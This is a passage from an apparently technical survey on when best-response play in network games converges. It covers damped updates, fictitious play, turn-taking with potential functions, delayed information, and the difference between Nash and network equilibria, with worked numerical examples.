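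The example of four linked players with best response max{0, 1 − 1.5 × (average of the other three)} needs a different argument, because the full update increases distances near the equilibrium. If all four players hold the same signal z, one round replaces it with (1 − λ)z + λ max{0, 1 − 1.5z}. Near the equilibrium value of 0.4, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 2.5λ. The table shows the signal over time when it starts at 0.

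| Weight on new information | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | Rises towards 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Stays at 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Approaches 0.4 from alternating sides |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | Alternates between 0.16 and 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Alternates between 0 and 1 |
| 1/k | 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | Falls towards 0.4 |

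Any λ below 0.8 leads to the equilibrium, because moving from any permitted starting point a fraction λ of the way to the best responses then lowers the game's potential function U. For example, if all four players move from 0 to λ, U changes by 5λ² − 4λ, which is negative for λ below 0.8 and lowest at λ = 0.4.

At λ = 0.4, the error that all players share disappears in one round, but differences between their signals shrink by only a fifth per round (a factor of 1 − 0.5λ = 0.8). At λ = 2/3, both kinds of error shrink by a third per round, the best rate possible here with a fixed λ.

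Mathematicians describe this kind of limited overshooting with strict pseudo-contractions. A map T has this property if, for some κ below 1 and all x and y,

‖T(x) − T(y)‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖² + κ‖(x − T(x)) − (y − T(y))‖².

With κ = 0, T is nonexpansive. A positive κ allows T to increase distances, but only in proportion to how differently it moves the two points. The calculation for nonexpansive maps then gives a reduction of at least λ(1 − κ − λ)‖T(x) − x‖² in the squared distance, so any λ below 1 − κ works. Near their equilibrium, the four players have κ = 0.2, so the limit is again 0.8.

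According to *A rate of asymptotic regularity for the Mann iteration of κ-strict pseudo-contractions* (2014), Browder and Petryshyn proved convergence for a fixed mixing weight, and Marino and Xu extended the result to varying weights. The reduction in each round also limits how long convergence can take. If play starts within D of an equilibrium, the gap between T(x) and x falls to ε within about D²/(λ(1 − κ − λ)ε²) rounds. *Quantitative results on Fejer monotone sequences* (2014) contains a formula of this form. Halving ε quadruples this bound, although play often converges much faster.

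### How far damping can help

*On the convergence of discrete-time linear systems* (Belgioioso, Fabiani and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for linear updates, the Mann rule converges from every starting point if and only if the update is a strict pseudo-contraction under some measure of distance. This condition allows eigenvalues of any size if their real parts are below 1. It also allows an eigenvalue of exactly 1 if it does not make errors build up. Fixed mixing converges under the same condition if λ is below 1 − κ. Players who don't know κ can use shrinking steps, which eventually fall below that limit.

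Memory of past averages removes the gap between uniqueness and convergence for substitutes on symmetric networks. If everyone reacts to the average with strength δ and the smallest-eigenvalue condition holds, play converges for any λ below 2/(1 + δ), by the potential argument above. With 101 fully linked players and δ = 50, plain best responses far overshoot the equilibrium, even though it is unique. Mixing with λ = 0.03 leads to the equilibrium, but differences between players take about 46 rounds to halve.

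Damping also helps in the earlier game with one imitator and three players who do less when others do more, even though that game has no potential function. If play starts close enough to the equilibrium, it converges to it for any λ below about 0.7.

For complements above the uniqueness threshold, damping slows the growth of errors but does not stop it. If a full update multiplies some error by μ > 1, a damped update that puts weight λ on the full update multiplies it by 1 + λ(μ − 1), which is still above 1.

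Belgioioso and colleagues also give an example on the boundary. Two players have costs x_1x_2 and −x_1x_2, and each repeatedly moves its action against the slope of its own cost. The corresponding update has eigenvalues 1 ± i, whose real parts are exactly 1. Starting from (1/2, 0) with steps of 1/(k + 1), the players circle the equilibrium without approaching it. The example uses gradient steps because a player with no limits on its action has no best response to a linear cost.

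Shrinking steps can also make convergence much slower. In the four-player game, 1/k steps multiply the differences between players by 1 − 0.5/k in round k. About 0.6% of the initial differences remain after 10,000 rounds, whereas fixed mixing with λ = 2/3 reduces them by as much in 13 rounds. When Belgioioso and colleagues simulated three agents seeking agreement, steps of 2/√k reached small tolerances faster than steps of 2/k.

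### Guarantees for constrained games

Parise and colleagues prove convergence when players face constraints and their actions have several components. Their theorem has three cases besides the result for plain best responses in the previous section. In some of these, each update uses several communication rounds, and in each round every player replaces its estimate with the weighted average of its neighbours' estimates. The number of rounds per update is ν.

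| Update | Communication rounds | Costs, for every player i | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixing, any λ between 0 and 1 | Any ν, all after the response | M_i positive semidefinite | ‖P‖ ≤ 1 |
| No mixing | Even ν, half before the response and half after | C symmetric and negative definite, and q_iQ + C positive semidefinite | P symmetric |
| Shrinking steps | Even ν, half before the response and half after | C symmetric and positive definite | P symmetric |

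When actions are single numbers and Q = 1, the cost conditions are |C| ≤ q_i, −q_i ≤ C < 0 and C > 0. Fixed mixing therefore covers the borderline |C| = q_i, where plain best responses may cycle. In the opinion game, this allows for people with no stubbornness. The last row covers substitutes of any strength, including Parise and colleagues' electricity game, whose parameters are far outside the range for plain best responses.

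The proof of the last row shows why half of the averaging comes first. With substitutes, the response moves against the signal. Let h = ν/2, so that the full update is T(z) = Pʰx*(Pʰz), where x* gives everyone's optimal response. For single-number actions and two lists of signals r and s, the symmetry of P gives

(T(r) − T(s))′(r − s) = (x*(Pʰr) − x*(Pʰs))′(Pʰr − Pʰs) ≤ 0.

The same averages now appear on both sides of the product, so T also moves against the signals and is therefore a strict pseudo-contraction. If all the averaging came after the response, the two sides would contain different averages and the product could be positive.

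These two results concern a different game from the one with a single communication round. With ν = 2, player i's weight on its own action is the sum of P_ij² over all j, which is always positive on a symmetric network. In the four-player example, this weight is 1/3 for each player. In the state given by the theorem, players then respond optimally to averages they treat as fixed, so the state need not be a Nash equilibrium.

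After two rounds of communication, each of the two copiers gets its own action back. If they start at 0 and 1, they stay there, so the process converges at once, but neither matches the other. Parise and colleagues mainly use many rounds, to approximate the population average.

### The opinion simulation

Parise and colleagues also ran their two-topic opinion simulation using the rule with memory, on the same three kinds of network. They drew initial opinions uniformly at random, then moved each stubborn person's opinions to the nearest pair that differed by at most 0.3. They built the small-world networks from two-way rings by adding each possible shortcut with probability 0.3, and gave every network doubly stochastic weights.

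The simulations covered 50 networks and populations for each case. When half the people had θ = 1, the other half were followers, and everyone used fixed mixing, runs took about 10 to 80 rounds on average, compared with 7 to 14 for entirely stubborn populations under plain best responses. Population size again had only a mild effect.

The comparison does not show how much memory alone slows convergence, because the population and the rule changed together. Followers also slow convergence, because nothing pulls them towards a fixed view. Memory can slow even a population that would converge without it. If everyone has θ = 1, plain responses at least halve the error each round, but with λ = 1/2 the error is only guaranteed to fall to 3/4 of its previous value. The number of rounds that guarantees a 100,000-fold reduction then rises from 17 to about 40. Parise and colleagues do not state which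 λ they used.

Stopping once no signal changes by more than 0.00001 in a round also slightly favours mixing. A mixed signal moves only a fraction λ of the way to the new average, so a small change in one round can leave a larger gap. The mild effect of population size also depends on the stubborn half, as the ring of 500 followers shows.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a way to find equilibria of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a network game, each player responds to the average of everything its neighbours have done so far. If m_k is that average after k rounds, then

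m_k = m_{k−1} + (1/k)(σ_k − m_{k−1}),

where σ_k is the latest neighbour aggregate. This is the Mann rule with steps of 1/k. Fixed mixing gives recent rounds more weight, whereas fictitious play weights all rounds equally.

In *Equilibria and Convergence of Fictitious Play on Network Aggregative Games* (2022), Hussain and Belardinelli studied fictitious play in games where players have finitely many actions. A player's state is a list of probabilities, one per action, and a matrix gives the player's payoff from each action against the neighbours' weighted average. The best response can jump from one action to another after a tiny change in that average, so the results for quadratic costs don't apply. Hussain and Belardinelli therefore work in continuous time.

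In zero-sum games, the players' time averages converge to a set of fixed points, which are Nash equilibria if nobody puts weight on their own action. The proof rewrites the game as a collection of two-player games along the links and applies an earlier theorem by Ewerhart and Valkanova.

Their second theorem covers every payoff matrix, again without own weights. A player's regret is the average payoff its best single action would have earned against the same neighbours' behaviour, minus the average payoff it actually earned. Under fictitious play, regret tends to zero even if play never settles, because a player's current action is always the one that would have done best so far. The total payoff of the best single action therefore grows at the same rate as the player's actual total. The gap between the two totals stays constant once play has begun, so the average gap tends to zero.

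Absence of regret is a much weaker property than Nash equilibrium. Hussain and Belardinelli show this with three players in a line, each with three actions. With zero-sum payoffs, play settles at the equilibrium, where every action has probability 1/3. After a small change to one end player's payoffs, play circles the equilibrium forever. The players still have no regret in the long run, although anyone who predicted the cycle could do better. When they varied the payoffs and the middle player's weights over wide ranges, play always cycled.

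Hussain and Belardinelli then added random errors to the aggregates that players observe. In a zero-sum game with 20 players, play still settled, but not at the Nash equilibrium. With three players on a line, weak noise shrank the cycle, and stronger noise seemed to lead play to the equilibrium. That may be specific to this example, because its equilibrium gives all actions equal probability. In three other games, whose equilibria give some actions zero probability, noise moved the point where play settled towards more even probabilities. This shift levelled off as noise increased. Hussain and Belardinelli do not prove a theorem about these effects.

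Later work extends the approach in several directions:

- *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) treats play in rounds as a slightly disturbed version of continuous-time play, which transfers convergence results for zero-sum network games to discrete rounds.
- In *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2025), players track only how many others choose each action, not who chooses it. If payoffs are sums over pairs of players, this produces the same actions as ordinary fictitious play, so it converges in zero-sum and potential games. Whether it converges more widely than ordinary fictitious play in other anonymous games is an open question.
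- *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) studies large populations whose members choose actions according to their regrets. In weighted zero-sum games, play converges to a single quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better actions more often but not always. In weighted potential games, it converges to a connected set of such equilibria.

### Would a selfish player damp its response?

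A player does best against its neighbours' latest actions by responding fully to them. Under the rule with memory, it responds to partly outdated information, which seems to require cooperation that a selfish player has no reason to offer.

Parise and colleagues emphasise that players in their algorithms still choose optimal responses, whereas players in gradient methods take small steps in a direction that lowers their cost. This only partly answers the objection, because a player also needs a reason to prefer the filtered signal to the latest average.

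One such reason is that the latest average can be a poor forecast. In the four-player game, let each player's cost be x² + 3σx − 2x, which gives the best response used above. When all four respond fully, they alternate between 0, where each has a cost of 0, and 1, where each has a cost of 2 because the others have also moved to 1. Their average cost is 1, compared with −0.16 in equilibrium. Suppose instead that one player responds to the average of all past aggregates and the other three still respond fully. Its effort settles at 0.4 and its average cost falls to −0.16, so it gains from damping even though nobody else does it. The others alternate between 0 and 0.8, at an average cost of 0.32.

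A more sophisticated player might try to predict the cycle. *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem* (Puu, 2006) examines this idea for competing firms with linear demand. When each firm expects its rivals to repeat their last output, the market follows a two-period cycle. If firms learn the cycle and plan for it, their reactions double its length. Only a fixed point stays the same once firms have learned it.

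Players may also face a cost for changing their actions. Suppose a player with no binding constraint has a cost with curvature q, plus a penalty of m times the squared change in its action. Its best choice is then to move a fraction q/(q + m) of the way to its usual best response, so m = 1.5q gives λ = 0.4. This penalty is zero when nobody moves, so the equilibrium stays the same. In *The Nash Equilibrium with Inertia in Population Games* (2019), by contrast, people switch only if the gain exceeds a fixed switching cost, so play can stop at points that are not ordinary Nash equilibria.

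Neither argument proves that players should follow the rule forever. *Best-Response Mechanisms* identifies games in which a player does best by repeatedly best responding if everyone else does the same. *Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (2012) applies the same test to response rules in general, requiring that no player can raise its total payoff by switching to another rule while the others keep to theirs.

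The four-player game fails this test. If one player holds its effort at 1 forever and the others use damped responses, the others' efforts settle at 0.25. The first player's cost is then −0.25, lower than its equilibrium cost of −0.16. It could gain as much on average if the others responded without damping, so the weakness comes from short-sighted responses, not memory.

In laboratory markets with four firms, full simultaneous responses should make output oscillate between extremes. People's average output instead came close to the equilibrium, although it fluctuated a good deal. This fits some form of damping, but people also imitated each other, so the result does not confirm any particular rule.

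Incentives matter less when one person or program computes the whole equilibrium. *A Resource Allocation Tournament* (2026) combines damped updates with random sampling and mixes over all nearly optimal actions. After 1,000 iterations, this method found a strategy against which an opponent's best response earns about 0.257, compared with 0.25 in equilibrium.

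## When players move one at a time

Damped responses converge because each player moves only part of the way to a best response before the others react. Taking turns has a similar effect, but lets players respond fully and without memory. Play in turns converges when influence between players is mutual, however strongly they react, but it can cycle when links are one-way or lopsided. Even when play converges, it may appear to have stopped changing long before it reaches equilibrium.

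### A function that every move raises

Suppose player i's best response is max{0, 1 − δz_i}, where z_i is the sum of its neighbours' efforts. Let G be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked players and a 0 everywhere else. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours analysed this game with the potential function

V(x) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i²/2) − (δ/2) x′Gx.

Now let player i move while the others stay put. The product x′Gx contains each linked pair twice, so the part of V that involves x_i is

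x_i(1 − δz_i) − x_i²/2.

This is a parabola in x_i with its peak at 1 − δz_i. If the peak is at zero or above, it is the player's best response. If the peak is below zero, V falls as x_i rises from zero, so the permitted action that maximises V is x_i = 0, which is again the best response. A player who changes its action to a best response therefore raises V by at least m²/2, where m is the length of the move.

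In the earlier game with four linked players and δ = 1/2, the players jump between 0 and 1 forever if they all move at the same time. When they start at zero and take turns, the first player exerts 1 because nobody else is contributing. The second then exerts 0.5, the third 0.25 and the fourth 0.125. On its next turn, the first player cuts its effort to 0.5625.

| After | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | V |
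|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.664 |
| Round 2 | 0.563 | 0.531 | 0.391 | 0.258 | 0.779 |
| Round 3 | 0.410 | 0.471 | 0.431 | 0.344 | 0.797 |
| Equilibrium | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

V has an upper limit because efforts are bounded, so the players' moves must shrink towards zero. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, state the general result for symmetric weights of either sign and efforts between zero and a cap. Play converges to a Nash equilibrium if no player ever waits longer than some fixed number of turns and the game has finitely many equilibria. On any given network, the number of equilibria is finite for almost every choice of standalone efforts.

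Players may stop short of their best response or overshoot it, provided that each move reduces their distance from it by at least a fixed fraction. A parabola is symmetric around its peak, so any point closer to the peak is higher.

None of this requires a bound on δ. When there are several equilibria, the order of moves can determine which one play reaches. Suppose two players with δ = 2 both start at zero. Whoever moves first exerts an effort of 1, and the other free rides. An effort of 1/3 each is also an equilibrium, but play that starts near it moves away because each response doubles the distance from it.

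### Changing the units

The potential function V relies on symmetry because a single term describes both i's effect on j and j's effect on i. Let w_ij be how strongly player i reacts to player j, so that i's best response is t_i − Σ_j w_ij x_j, cut off at its limits. If w_ij and w_ji differ, V no longer works in its current form, but a change of units may fix it.

Suppose we record player i's action as y_i = a_i x_i, with a_i positive. This is like switching one firm's accounts from euros to dollars, and it changes neither the equilibria nor the moves that lead to them. It does change the strength of each reaction from w_ij to w_ij a_i/a_j. The rescaled network is symmetric if

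a_i² w_ij = a_j² w_ji for every pair of players.

For the two players who react to each other with strengths 4 and 1/5, multiplying only player 2's numbers by √20 makes both strengths √0.8.

Bayer and colleagues prove that suitable units exist exactly when the network meets two requirements:

- Every link runs in both directions, and both directions have the same sign.
- Around every loop of three or more players, the product of the strengths is the same in both directions.

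The second requirement, on loops of three or more players, is Kolmogorov's condition for a Markov chain to be reversible, meaning that the random process looks the same forwards and backwards in time. A line or a tree has no such loops, so any two-way weights of matching sign are enough. Bayer and colleagues also prove that no other network has a quadratic function that peaks, in each player's own action, at that player's best response. Proving convergence on other networks therefore needs a different argument.

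Averaging on an undirected network meets both requirements. If player i gives equal weight to each of its d_i neighbours, P_ij = 1/d_i for every neighbour j. This matrix is not symmetric when some players have more neighbours than others, but multiplying row i by d_i makes both entries for each link equal to 1, so a_i² = d_i satisfies the equation above. For simultaneous play, the spectral-norm condition holds on such a network only if everyone has the same number of neighbours.

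In the opinion game, the corresponding function is

D(x) = Σ_links (x_i − x_j)² + Σ_i d_i θ_i (x_i − s_i)²,

and it falls whenever a person moves to their best response. D counts each disagreement once, although both people bear it, so a move that lowers D can still raise the total cost to the group.

In the three-person line without stubbornness, if everyone moves simultaneously from (0, 0, 1), their positions alternate forever. If they instead move in the order left, middle, right, the left person stays at 0, the middle person moves to 1/2 and the right person copies that. The left person then moves to 1/2 too, and all three agree. If the right person moves first, they copy the middle person's 0, and everyone agrees on 0 immediately.

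### Directed networks

Bayer and colleagues' simplest example of failure is a one-way ring of three players with substitutes. Player 1 reacts to player 3, player 2 to player 1, and player 3 to player 2, each with the best response 1 minus the other's effort. The only equilibrium is an effort of 1/2 each. From (1, 0, 0), let the players move in the order 3, 1, 2:

1. Player 3 sees that player 2 is doing nothing and moves to 1, giving (1, 0, 1).
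2. Player 1 sees player 3's effort and stops, giving (0, 0, 1).
3. Player 2 sees that player 1 has stopped and moves to 1, giving (0, 1, 1).

Three more moves give (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and then (1, 0, 0) again. No player ever exerts an effort of 1/2 from this start, whatever the order of moves, because every best response to an effort of 0 or 1 is itself 0 or 1.

Such cycles can also occur when links run both ways. A later version of *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (2022) includes a ring in which each player reacts to one neighbour with strength w and to the other with strength w + 1. With w = 1, multiplying the strengths around the ring gives 1 in one direction and 8 in the other, so no change of units makes the network symmetric. An effort of 1/2 then travels round the ring forever, as the effort of 1 does above.

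Links with opposite signs can also cause cycles. Bayer and colleagues describe a host that works harder when a parasite is active, with best response 1 + 2x_2, and a parasite that does less when the host is active, with best response 1 − x_1/2. From (1, 0), the parasite raises its effort to 1/2 and the host responds by raising its own to 2. The parasite then stops and lives off the host, and the host returns to 1. This cycle repeats, so play never reaches the unique equilibrium at (1.5, 0.25).

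In both the one-way ring and the host-parasite pair, influence is just strong enough to keep the cycle going. If the players on the one-way ring move in the same order but react with strength δ below 1, each move multiplies the error by −δ, and play converges. More generally, Bayer and colleagues prove that play in turns converges to the unique equilibrium on any network, in any order, if every player keeps getting turns and the spectral radius of the matrix of reaction strengths, with all signs made positive, is below 1. This bound on the spectral radius also guaranteed convergence for simultaneous moves.

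One potential function for these games is minus a weighted sum of the players' distances from their best responses. When a player moves to its best response, its own distance falls to zero, but the move also shifts the other players' best responses, which can increase their distances. If the spectral radius is below 1, we can choose the weights in the sum so that, once weighted, these increases always add up to less than the mover's reduction.

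This class includes every network without one-way loops, however strong its links. For example, pollution from cities along a river affects only the cities downstream, so the cities' choices settle one after another, starting from the source.

Overshooting is less safe here than on symmetric networks. On the one-way ring with δ = 0.9, a player at 1 whose best response is 0.1 might overshoot and drop to 0. Bayer and colleagues point out that errors of this size are enough to bring back the six-step cycle.

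### How long it takes

Misiak and Dziubiński study the speed of turn-taking in the symmetric game with substitutes, for δ between 0 and 1. Each of the n players is equally likely to move next. They count time in rounds of n moves, so each player moves once per round on average.

They call an equilibrium stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. Whether it is stable depends only on the active players, provided that each inactive player would strictly lose by contributing. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of the network among the active players. The equilibrium is stable if δ|λ_min| is below 1 and unstable otherwise. Near a stable equilibrium, the error after t moves shrinks like

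exp(−(1 + δλ_min)t/n).

The proof tracks how far V is below its value at the equilibrium. On average, a random move closes at least a fraction (1 + δλ_min)/n of this gap. Because the gap is proportional to the square of the error, this argument alone gives a bound on the error with only half the exponent of the bound on the gap.

With two players, we can calculate the rate exactly. If the same player moves twice in a row, the second move changes nothing. Each time the turn passes to the other player, the error shrinks by a factor of δ. The turn passes on about half of all moves, so the error after t moves is roughly δ^(t/2). For δ close to 1, this is almost the same as exp(−(1 − δ)t/2), the rate in the formula.

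At δ = 0.5 the two players' error therefore halves about once per round, but at δ = 0.99 halving takes about 69 rounds. At δ = 1, where the equilibrium stops being unique, play ends after one move because the first player raises the total to 1 and the second then has no reason to change. Simulations of 100 players who were all linked to each other showed the same pattern, with a sharp slowdown just below δ = 1, and the smallest eigenvalue of that network is also −1.

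Play can converge at different speeds on two networks with the same eigenvalues. Misiak and Dziubiński compare two such networks of five players. One is a star, with four outer players linked to a central one. The other is a ring of four players plus a fifth who has no links. The smallest eigenvalue of both is −2, so both have a unique equilibrium for δ below 1/2.

On the ring, all players are active up to that threshold, and convergence becomes very slow near it. At δ = 0.49, the factor 1 + δλ_min is 0.02, so the error takes about 35 rounds to halve. On the star, the central player drops out at δ = 1/4, because its four neighbours then provide all it needs. The active outer players have no links to each other, so each goes straight to an effort of 1 on its next turn. Convergence on the star slows only slightly, and only away from the threshold.

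Play can converge extremely slowly on long lines when δ is near 1/2. With 101 players and δ = 1/2, simulated runs took between 3,500 and 5,000 rounds. While all the players are active, 1 + δλ_min is only about 0.0005.

### Play that settles and then reorganises

The formula applies only once play is near an equilibrium. Before that, players can spend a long time approaching a state that isn't an equilibrium.

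With five players in a line and δ = 0.99, the only stable equilibrium is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). If everyone starts at zero and the second and fourth players move first, the efforts become (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The middle player does nothing because both neighbours are working hard. The two players at each end now form a separate pair, and each pair slowly approaches an equal split of 1/(1 + δ), or 0.5025 each.

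The middle player's neighbours approach that level from above. At that level, they would contribute slightly too little to keep the middle player inactive, and its best response would be 0.005. It becomes active only when they are very close to that level, which takes about 525 alternating moves in each pair, or over 500 rounds. Its small contribution makes its neighbours contribute less, so the players at the ends contribute more, and play moves to (1, 0, 1, 0, 1).

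Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. They prove that the chance of such a slow start on this line is at least 8%, and 20.89% of 10,000 simulated runs converged slowly.

A simulation can easily miss the reshuffle. If it stops once every player is within 0.0001 of its best response, it ends after about 460 alternating moves per pair, before the middle player has done anything. Misiak and Dziubiński used a tolerance ten times smaller to show it. Being close to equilibrium in payoffs doesn't rule out a reshuffle either. When both pairs have reached their equal splits, the middle player is at 0 and will end at 1, even though the players are already in an ε-Nash equilibrium where none can gain more than about 0.000013 by deviating.

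One reshuffle can set off another. Misiak and Dziubiński join copies of the five-player line so that, when one copy reshuffles, a player in the next loses the neighbour that allowed it to free ride. With ten copies, they got ten reshuffles in a row. They prove that for any δ between 0.618 and 1 and any time limit, there is a network where the expected time to the last change in the set of active players exceeds that limit.

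A reshuffle can also happen without two separate groups. In another example, at δ = 0.55, six players form a line, and a seventh has links to the first, third and fifth. These three start at 1 and everyone else at 0. As the six players adjust towards a state in which all of them are active, the seventh player's neighbours do less and less, until the seventh becomes active too. In the end, the three players who started at 1 are at 0 and the other four are at 1.

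### Cliques, and networks drawn at random

The slow pairs on the line are an example of a general pattern. Misiak and Dziubiński prove that for δ between 0.618 and 1, the active players in any stable equilibrium form separate cliques. Each player in a clique is linked to every other member and to no active player outside it. In a clique of k players, each exerts effort 1/(1 + (k − 1)δ).

The number 0.618 is the inverse of the golden ratio, and it comes from a line of four players, whose smallest eigenvalue is −1.618. Stability requires every connected group of active players to have a smallest eigenvalue above −1/δ, which is itself above −1.618 for these values of δ. The smallest eigenvalue is lower for a star with three outer players (−1.73) and a ring of four (−2). A group that contains any of these three patterns has a smallest eigenvalue at least as low as the pattern's, so it cannot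 be stable. The only connected groups that avoid all three are single cliques and two overlapping cliques, and Misiak and Dziubiński show that overlapping cliques cannot all be active when δ is between 1/2 and 1.

On a line, each clique is a single player or a pair, and the number of ways to arrange them grows by about 24% with each additional player. At most one of these equilibria has no pairs, so play on a line of 100 players almost always ends with some pairs. Near δ = 1 every pair is slow, and none of the simulated runs on the 100-player line was fast.

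The simulations on random networks mostly used 100 players. Misiak and Dziubiński drew a single network for each setting, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

When δ was below the uniqueness threshold, play generally converged quickly. Near the threshold, the speed depended on the type of network. If every player has d links, an equilibrium in which all players exert effort 1/(1 + dδ) exists for every δ, but it becomes unstable at the threshold. With d = 80 and δ = 0.125, play first approached equal efforts and then slowly drifted away from them. When each pair of players instead had a fixed chance of being linked, some players were already inactive below the threshold, and play did not slow down comparably.

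When δ was between the threshold and 0.618, players kept dropping out and coming back. In one run with five links per player and δ = 0.35, most players were near their final efforts by round 100, but the set of active players last changed around round 300. Two runs with the same network and δ but different orders of moves could look entirely different. As δ rose, the active groups became smaller and the paths more regular.

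The results were clearer for networks that grow by attaching newcomers to well-connected players. When each newcomer brought one link, the slowdowns came at δ = 0.434, 0.5, 0.618 and 1. The last two values are the stability limits for lines of four and two players, respectively. The slowdown at 0.5 came from a player with three pairs attached, who can drop out only when 3δ/(1 + δ) reaches 1.

When δ was above 0.618, the random networks behaved much like cliques with occasional reshuffles. At δ = 0.99, one run with ten links per player had three reshuffles in a row, and in another run, a group of three replaced several active pairs.

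### Responding to old information

So far, each player has known its neighbours' current actions when it moves. If information arrives late, taking turns can lose its advantage. Suppose two players who copy each other start at 0 and 1. With current information, the first copies the second and they agree at once. Now suppose the second player always sees the first player's previous action instead of its current one. The first player moves to 1, and the second, still seeing 0, moves to 0. The first then copies this 0, and the second, now seeing the earlier 1, moves to 1, which returns both players to their starting actions.

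Cenedese and colleagues prove that play converges despite delays if the information is not too old. Their players have the averaging costs described earlier, and a random draw decides who moves next. The moving player knows its own current action, but what it knows about each neighbour may be up to D updates old. Play converges with probability 1 if

D < N√p / (2(1 − a)) − 1/(2√p),

where N is the number of players, p is the smallest chance that any player has of moving next, and a is the smallest own weight. As in their result for simultaneous play, the limit is a network equilibrium.

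With N = 100 players, equal chances and a smallest own weight of a = 0.5, p is 0.01 and the bound is 10 − 5 = 5. To guarantee convergence, information must be less than 5 updates old, which is less than a twentieth of a full round of 100 updates. With equal chances, the bound simplifies to (√N/2) × a/(1 − a). It grows only with the square root of the population and shrinks quickly when own weights are small. If a = 0.1, 100 players are not guaranteed to converge with a delay of even one update.

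The bound also appears to be too generous, because the proof treats averaging and responding together as if they had the same damping as averaging alone. Cenedese and colleagues' own lemma gives a weaker property for the combination, with the constant 1/(1 + a) instead of 1 − a. With that constant, the bound for equal chances becomes a√N/2, which is 2.5 updates in the example.

For longer delays, Cenedese and colleagues have each player move only a fraction ψ of the way to its best response. Play then converges for any maximum delay D if

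ψ < Np / ((2D√p + 1)(1 − a)).

The table gives the limits for the same 100 players, both as stated and with the constant from the lemma.

| Maximum delay | Limit on ψ, as stated | Limit on ψ, with the lemma's constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 updates | 1 | 0.75 |
| 50 updates | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 500 updates (five rounds) | 0.020 | 0.015 |

For long delays, the permitted step is roughly inversely proportional to the delay. When steps are small, a neighbour's action cannot have changed much since the player last heard about it, so old information is still nearly right. Smaller steps also make convergence slower.

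Play can converge with much longer delays than the theorem allows. Cenedese and colleagues simulated ten people with opinions on three topics. A maximum delay of 2 updates made little difference compared with simultaneous play. A maximum of 50 updates, or five rounds, which is well outside the guarantee, slowed convergence and sometimes made the error rise, but opinions still settled. Convergence was slowest when people had very unequal chances of moving, with one person's chance below 2%, even though that case had no delay.

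Long delays did no lasting harm in that simulation because everyone was at least somewhat stubborn. A stubborn person's response shrinks the largest error in the opinions behind it by a fixed factor, even if those opinions are outdated. Once everyone has moved and the older opinions are no longer in use, the largest error has shrunk by at least that factor, so no bounded delay can prevent convergence. The delay bound matters for people with no stubbornness, whose responses do not shrink errors this way.

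Potential functions can also help when information is late and noisy. In *Asynchronous Schemes for Stochastic and Misspecified Potential Games and Nonconvex Optimization* (2017), costs depend on random events, so players cannot compute their best responses exactly and estimate them from samples. At each step, a randomly chosen player responds to delayed information about the others, with a penalty for moving far from its current action. If the estimation errors shrink suitably, play converges with probability 1 to a connected set of Nash equilibria. According to the paper's abstract, the results extend to weighted potential games, in which a player's gain from a move equals the change in the potential times a constant specific to that player. With quadratic costs, a network produces a weighted potential game if a change of units makes it symmetric, which is true of averaging on any undirected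 network.

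## Other kinds of equilibrium: own weight and shared constraints

Several of the convergence results above lead to a network equilibrium, in which each player's action is optimal if the player treats its average as fixed. When a player's own action is part of that average, this may not be a Nash equilibrium, in which each player also accounts for how changing its action would shift the average. When players share a constraint, such as a common capacity, the actions available to each player depend on what the others do, and best responses can cycle even in very simple games.

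### Counting one's own action

Suppose two players have private targets s = (0, 1), and each has the cost

½(y − z)² + ½(y − s)²,

where y is the player's own action and z is half its own action plus half the other's. A player who takes z as given chooses the midpoint of z and s. If both do this and z matches their actions, z is 1/2 and the network equilibrium is (1/4, 3/4).

A Nash player also takes into account that z moves half as far as y does. If x_j is the other player's action, y − z equals (y − x_j)/2, so the cost is ⅛(y − x_j)² + ½(y − s)² and the best response is (x_j + 4s)/5. The Nash equilibrium is (1/6, 5/6). Both players stay closer to their targets than if they treated z as fixed, because moving towards the average closes the gap by only half the distance moved.

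At the network equilibrium, player 1 has a cost of 0.0625 and could reduce it to 0.05625 by moving from 0.25 to 0.15. Player 2 could reduce its cost by the same amount, so the point is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.00625. But both players have lower costs there than at the Nash equilibrium, where each has a cost of 0.069.

More generally, let player i's cost be a private part f_i(y) plus ½(y − z_i)². When no constraint binds, the two kinds of player stop at different points:

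- A player who takes the average as given stops where f_i′(y) + (y − z_i) = 0.
- A Nash player stops where f_i′(y) + (1 − P_ii)(y − z_i) = 0.

The two conditions are the same if the own weight P_ii is zero. They also give the same equilibria if players have constraints but no private costs, because the factor 1 − P_ii then makes no difference. For the two players with targets 0 and 1, the equilibria depend on the own weight as follows.

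| Own weight | Network equilibrium | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| 1/2 | (1/4, 3/4) | (1/6, 5/6) |
| 3/4 | (1/6, 5/6) | (1/18, 17/18) |

With an own weight of 3/4, the Nash equilibrium has the lower total cost, so neither kind of equilibrium is always better for the group. In a large population where everyone reacts to the overall average, own weights are 1/N and the difference between the two equilibria is small.

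Whether Nash or network equilibrium is the better prediction depends on what the own weight represents. If a building's own demand raises the price it pays, a building that understands this will play Nash. In opinion models, Grammatico (2017), in *Proximal dynamics in multi-agent network games*, interprets the own weight as memory of one's current opinion. People then have no average to manipulate, and their opinions settle at the network equilibrium. Grammatico calls this equilibrium "Wardrop-like", after a concept from traffic theory in which each driver takes congestion as given.

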